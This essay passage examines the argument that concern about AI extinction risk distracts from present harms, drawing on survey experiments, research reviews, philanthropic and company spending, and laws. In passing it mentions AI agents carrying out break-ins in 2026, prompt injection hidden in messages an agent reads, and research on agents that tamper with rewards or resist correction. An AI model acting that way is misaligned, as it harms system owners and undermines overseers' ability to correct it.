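Calling two things urgent does not provide the staff to deal with them. Suppose a regulator has 50 inspectors to divide between the most powerful AI models and ordinary systems used in hiring and lending. The first few inspectors on any subject usually find the worst problems, so assume that four times as many inspectors achieve only twice as much. If the head of the agency considers the powerful models three times as important, and assigns *x* inspectors to them, the value of the agency's work is

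3√*x* + √(50 − *x*)

This is highest when *x* is 45. Even someone with a clear preference should leave five inspectors on the other subject, because they achieve more there than they would add to a team of 45.

The result depends on the preference being moderate. If the head considers the powerful models 100 times as important, the formula assigns less than a hundredth of one inspector to hiring and lending. Anyone who takes Bostrom's larger numbers literally will quickly reach a preference that strong, which is why appeals to balance do not satisfy them. The result also depends on small teams being useful. If it takes eight people to examine one hiring system properly, five will achieve little, and the agency may do better to hand hiring and lending to another body.

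A legislature's time is harder to divide than a staff of inspectors, because it may pass only one law on AI in several years and has to decide what that law covers. A law limited to models trained with enormous computing power would miss the small program that rejects job applicants, but covering every automated decision might leave enforcers with more paperwork from thousands of firms than they can handle. The EU covered both large models and hiring systems in one Act, and has already had to postpone the duties for hiring systems.

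The two agendas also sometimes conflict in ways that more money would not resolve. When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can examine the model for bias, and small firms can use it without depending on a large company. But no one can recall the copies if the model later turns out to have a dangerous ability.

Monitoring raises a similar conflict. A developer may want a complete record of what an agent read and did, to notice if it is getting out of control. If the agent has been working in someone's messages, that record is the kind of collection of private information that Whittaker wants nobody to build. The developer could log only the agent's actions. That would protect the people who wrote the messages, but it would also hide any prompt injection the messages contained.

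## Does attention to long-term risk take from near-term work?

The distraction argument holds that talk of human extinction draws attention, money and talent away from the harms AI already does. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the feared result as "deferred justice", because fair treatment has to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative risks. The mechanism is plausible, since newspapers have limited front-page space, parliaments have limited sitting days, and people take cues from one another about what matters.

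Warnings about extinction might make the public care less about present harms, lead researchers to neglect those harms, or reduce the funding and legislation that address them. Each of these is a factual claim that could be true without the others.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each alleged effect of talk about existential risk happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it took anything away from work on present harms. Critics claim, for example, that such talk has increased hype and investment. But the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about existential risk, and more investment would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms.

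Near-term work can also receive more money while its share of spending falls. Suppose spending on present harms doubles from £10 million to £20 million while spending on long-term risk grows from £10 million to £100 million. The share for present harms falls from a half to a sixth. The growth in long-term spending has left the people working on present harms worse off only if they would otherwise have received more than £20 million, which nobody can observe directly.

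### What people worry about

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

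The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | First result | Result in the June experiment |
|---|---|---|
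| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only one of the six ratings fell, by 0.42 points. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance even if every effect were zero. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in June. The June figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a real fall of 0.42 looks unlikely. Most of the rises are also too uncertain to mean much.

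Participants in June also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

The experiments measured effects within minutes of reading five headlines, but they cannot show the effects of years of coverage, partly because the control group had lived through that coverage too. By 2024, newspapers had been reporting warnings of extinction for about a year. If those reports had already made people less concerned about biased hiring software, concern would have been lower in every group, and comparing the groups would not have detected the drop.

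Rating scales also let people express both worries without choosing between them, whereas a voter or an editor may have to choose. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest. In the experiment, the extinction headlines didn't replace other news, since the control group read no headlines.

Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

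Polls from 2026 suggest that concern about AI is widespread but rarely a priority. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Gallup's polls, only about half a per cent name AI or advancing computer technology as the country's most important problem. These polls don't measure whether one worry about AI displaces another. But if so few people put AI first, subjects such as the cost of living probably take far more public attention from both present and future AI harms than either takes from the other.

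Campaigners who fear extinction may even have a reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see little connection to their own lives. They find that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

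### What makes the news

Events in 2026 complicate that finding. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that the summer's break-ins by AI agents, including the one at Hugging Face, made only a few headlines. They estimated that coverage was orders of magnitude greater when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned of extinction.

They think the break-ins got little attention because hacking is in the news every day and these attacks did no known harm to ordinary people. Extinction, by contrast, is easy to grasp and frightening. People working on AI safety were also eager to talk to journalists once something newsworthy had happened, and many readers were only then learning that some executives building AI thought it might kill everyone.

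This is good evidence that a prediction of disaster can get more coverage than a documented failure, though Narayanan and Kapoor gave their impression rather than a count of articles. It is weaker evidence of distraction, because the break-ins came first, so the coverage of Coxon cannot have displaced coverage of them in July. Many of the people who wanted more coverage of the break-ins were also worried about extinction, and were frustrated when the public took little notice.

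The coverage could still affect later reporting. An editor who sees how many people read about Coxon may give the next extinction warning more space than the next faulty benefits system. To find out, somebody would have to count stories on each subject over several years and account for what was happening in AI at the time.

### What researchers work on

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found plenty of safety papers on ordinary failures, which suggests that long-term worries have not taken over the field. Their search of Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. From these 2,783, they removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not aim to make it safe, or applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining 383 into eight kinds of risk.

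| Kind of risk, from most papers to fewest | What the papers deal with |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data that make a model less accurate |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings people cannot see, and breaches of privacy or ethical principles |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements or settings, and models that developers are slow to retrain |
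| Lack of control enforcement | Systems whose goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that do harm while learning by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Altered inputs and tampered training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that tamper with their rewards, modify themselves or resist correction, and existential risk itself |

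The order depends partly on the search terms. A paper had to contain a term for AI and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a common word in statistics, often used for methods that cope with bad data, so the search was almost certain to find many papers on noise and outliers. It had no terms for bias, fairness or privacy, so it probably missed much of the work on present harms.

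Relying on peer-reviewed work has the opposite effect, because much writing about advanced AI appears in company reports, preprints and online forums such as LessWrong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left most of this out. They also finished searching on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and peer review can take many months. Any shift that followed the extinction warnings of 2023 would barely have shown up in the databases by then.

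The review therefore shows that near-term safety research was plentiful and growing up to 2023, but not whether it would have grown faster without long-term concerns. It also raises, but does not test, the worry that if people come to think AI safety is only about extinction, engineers who doubt such forecasts may avoid the field and some of the public may resist useful safety measures. Work on present harms could then suffer even if long-term work took no money from it.

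### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller looked at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, selected those containing at least one of 216 terms associated with AI safety or AI ethics, and had a language model remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 that remained, about as many matched only ethics terms (2,959) as only safety terms (2,874), and 609 matched both.

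In their network of authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same group. Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, but some of their other figures make the division look less sharp:

- Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 per cent had used terms from both lists.
- The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration would occur in any network with the same shape.
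- Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other. That is below the 21.5 per cent expected by chance, but above the 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers.

The safety list also includes prompt injection, distributional shift and jailbreaking, all of which affect systems in use. The ethics list includes meaningful human control. Dividing research into safety and ethics is therefore not the same as dividing it into long-term and near-term work.

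Even a deep division between the two groups would not show that one takes resources from the other. Krakovna argued in 2018 that the two kinds of work attract different people, and researchers who seldom collaborate may also seldom compete. They could still be applying for the same university posts, which co-authorship data don't record. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction argument helps explain the division, but they don't try to establish whether the argument is true.

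### What companies study after release

Companies employ many of the leading safety researchers, and their published work has a gap in near-term research, as the distraction argument would predict. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classed 1,178 of the papers as work on safety or reliability.

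Companies increasingly focused their research on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of their papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6 per cent of university papers. After adjusting for papers with authors from several institutions, Strauss and colleagues counted 8 company papers on misinformation and 53 from universities. They found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families were already suing one chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

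The 4 per cent is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those about making models more capable, not just their safety research. By the same measure, 16 per cent of the companies' papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues also identified the high-risk areas by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", which could miss a study of how a chatbot advises patients.

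Work done before release can protect people now, as when a developer tests a model against prompt injection. The study mainly found a shortage of public research on how products behave once people use them.

Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of harms after release on both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, which encourages researchers to see the model itself as the source of danger. They did not test either explanation. Commercial incentives would be enough on their own, because a company that publishes evidence of harm from its chatbot may be giving it to people who are suing it. A useful test would compare companies whose leaders fear extinction with companies whose leaders dismiss the idea. If both neglect these harms to the same extent, fear of extinction is unlikely to be the main cause.

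### Where the money goes

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown quickly. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

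The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, itself a grantmaker, lists the other main funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another. They also include $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November.

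Funding for work on present harms is much smaller. In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a $500 million programme over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation. That averages $100 million a year, about an eighteenth of the 2026 safety total. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes the first pooled grants, made in May 2026, which included $500,000 for DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded. Also in 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for one new alignment organisation, Resolution.

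The gap is enormous, but there is little sign that safety funding caused it. The money comes largely from different donors. Coefficient Giving relies mainly on Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who are not among Humanity AI's founding partners. If Coefficient Giving's AI work were taking money from anything, it would most likely be from its other causes, global health and farm animal welfare, but it reports that its spending on those is also growing significantly.

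Funding for work on present harms also continued after the extinction warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. These grants count against the most pessimistic prediction, that established funders would stop funding such groups, but a few grants cannot show what would have happened without the warnings.

Some funding motivated by long-term risk pays for work on existing systems. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Classifying this funding only as long-term spending would leave out its value to any company running agents today.

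Spending inside the laboratories is much harder to establish. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus for a public share sale does not disclose what the company spends on safety research. Anthropic did say that 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety.

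Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. The July week may not be typical, but if it was and the 6 per cent applies to the whole sum, safety work used about $356 million of computing in those six months. That is slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed in all of 2025, and it leaves out salaries.

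The 6 per cent figure also does not separate near-term from long-term safety. Both compete more with the development of more capable models than with each other, and that development presumably accounts for most of the other 94 per cent. According to The Indian Express, the prospectus acknowledges that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

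There are no good figures that separate government spending on the two kinds of work. The Alignment Project, for example, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million. But its backers also include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so the total does not show how much the British government spends, let alone what it would otherwise have spent on present harms.

### Laws and official agendas

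There is no well-documented case of a government dropping a rule on present harms because of worries about extinction. The clearest sign of a shift is the agenda of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. That is reasonable if those bodies then act, but the agenda still gave long-term risk most of the time available to ministers and company heads.

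In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government's stated priorities included cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are happening now, so it set bias aside at least partly in favour of other near-term problems rather than long-term concerns.

The EU postponed its rules for hiring systems largely because the technical standards were late. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025, so the postponement could also be misread as putting exotic dangers ahead of ordinary ones.

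California's experience runs against the distraction argument. Legislators there debated catastrophic risk at length and still passed rules on present harms. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a series of AI bills, including several on deepfakes, but vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm.

In the United States, the two agendas have also advanced and suffered setbacks together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the public statement on extinction, required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of safety tests. It also directed federal agencies to act on discrimination, fraud, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, saying it held back American innovation.
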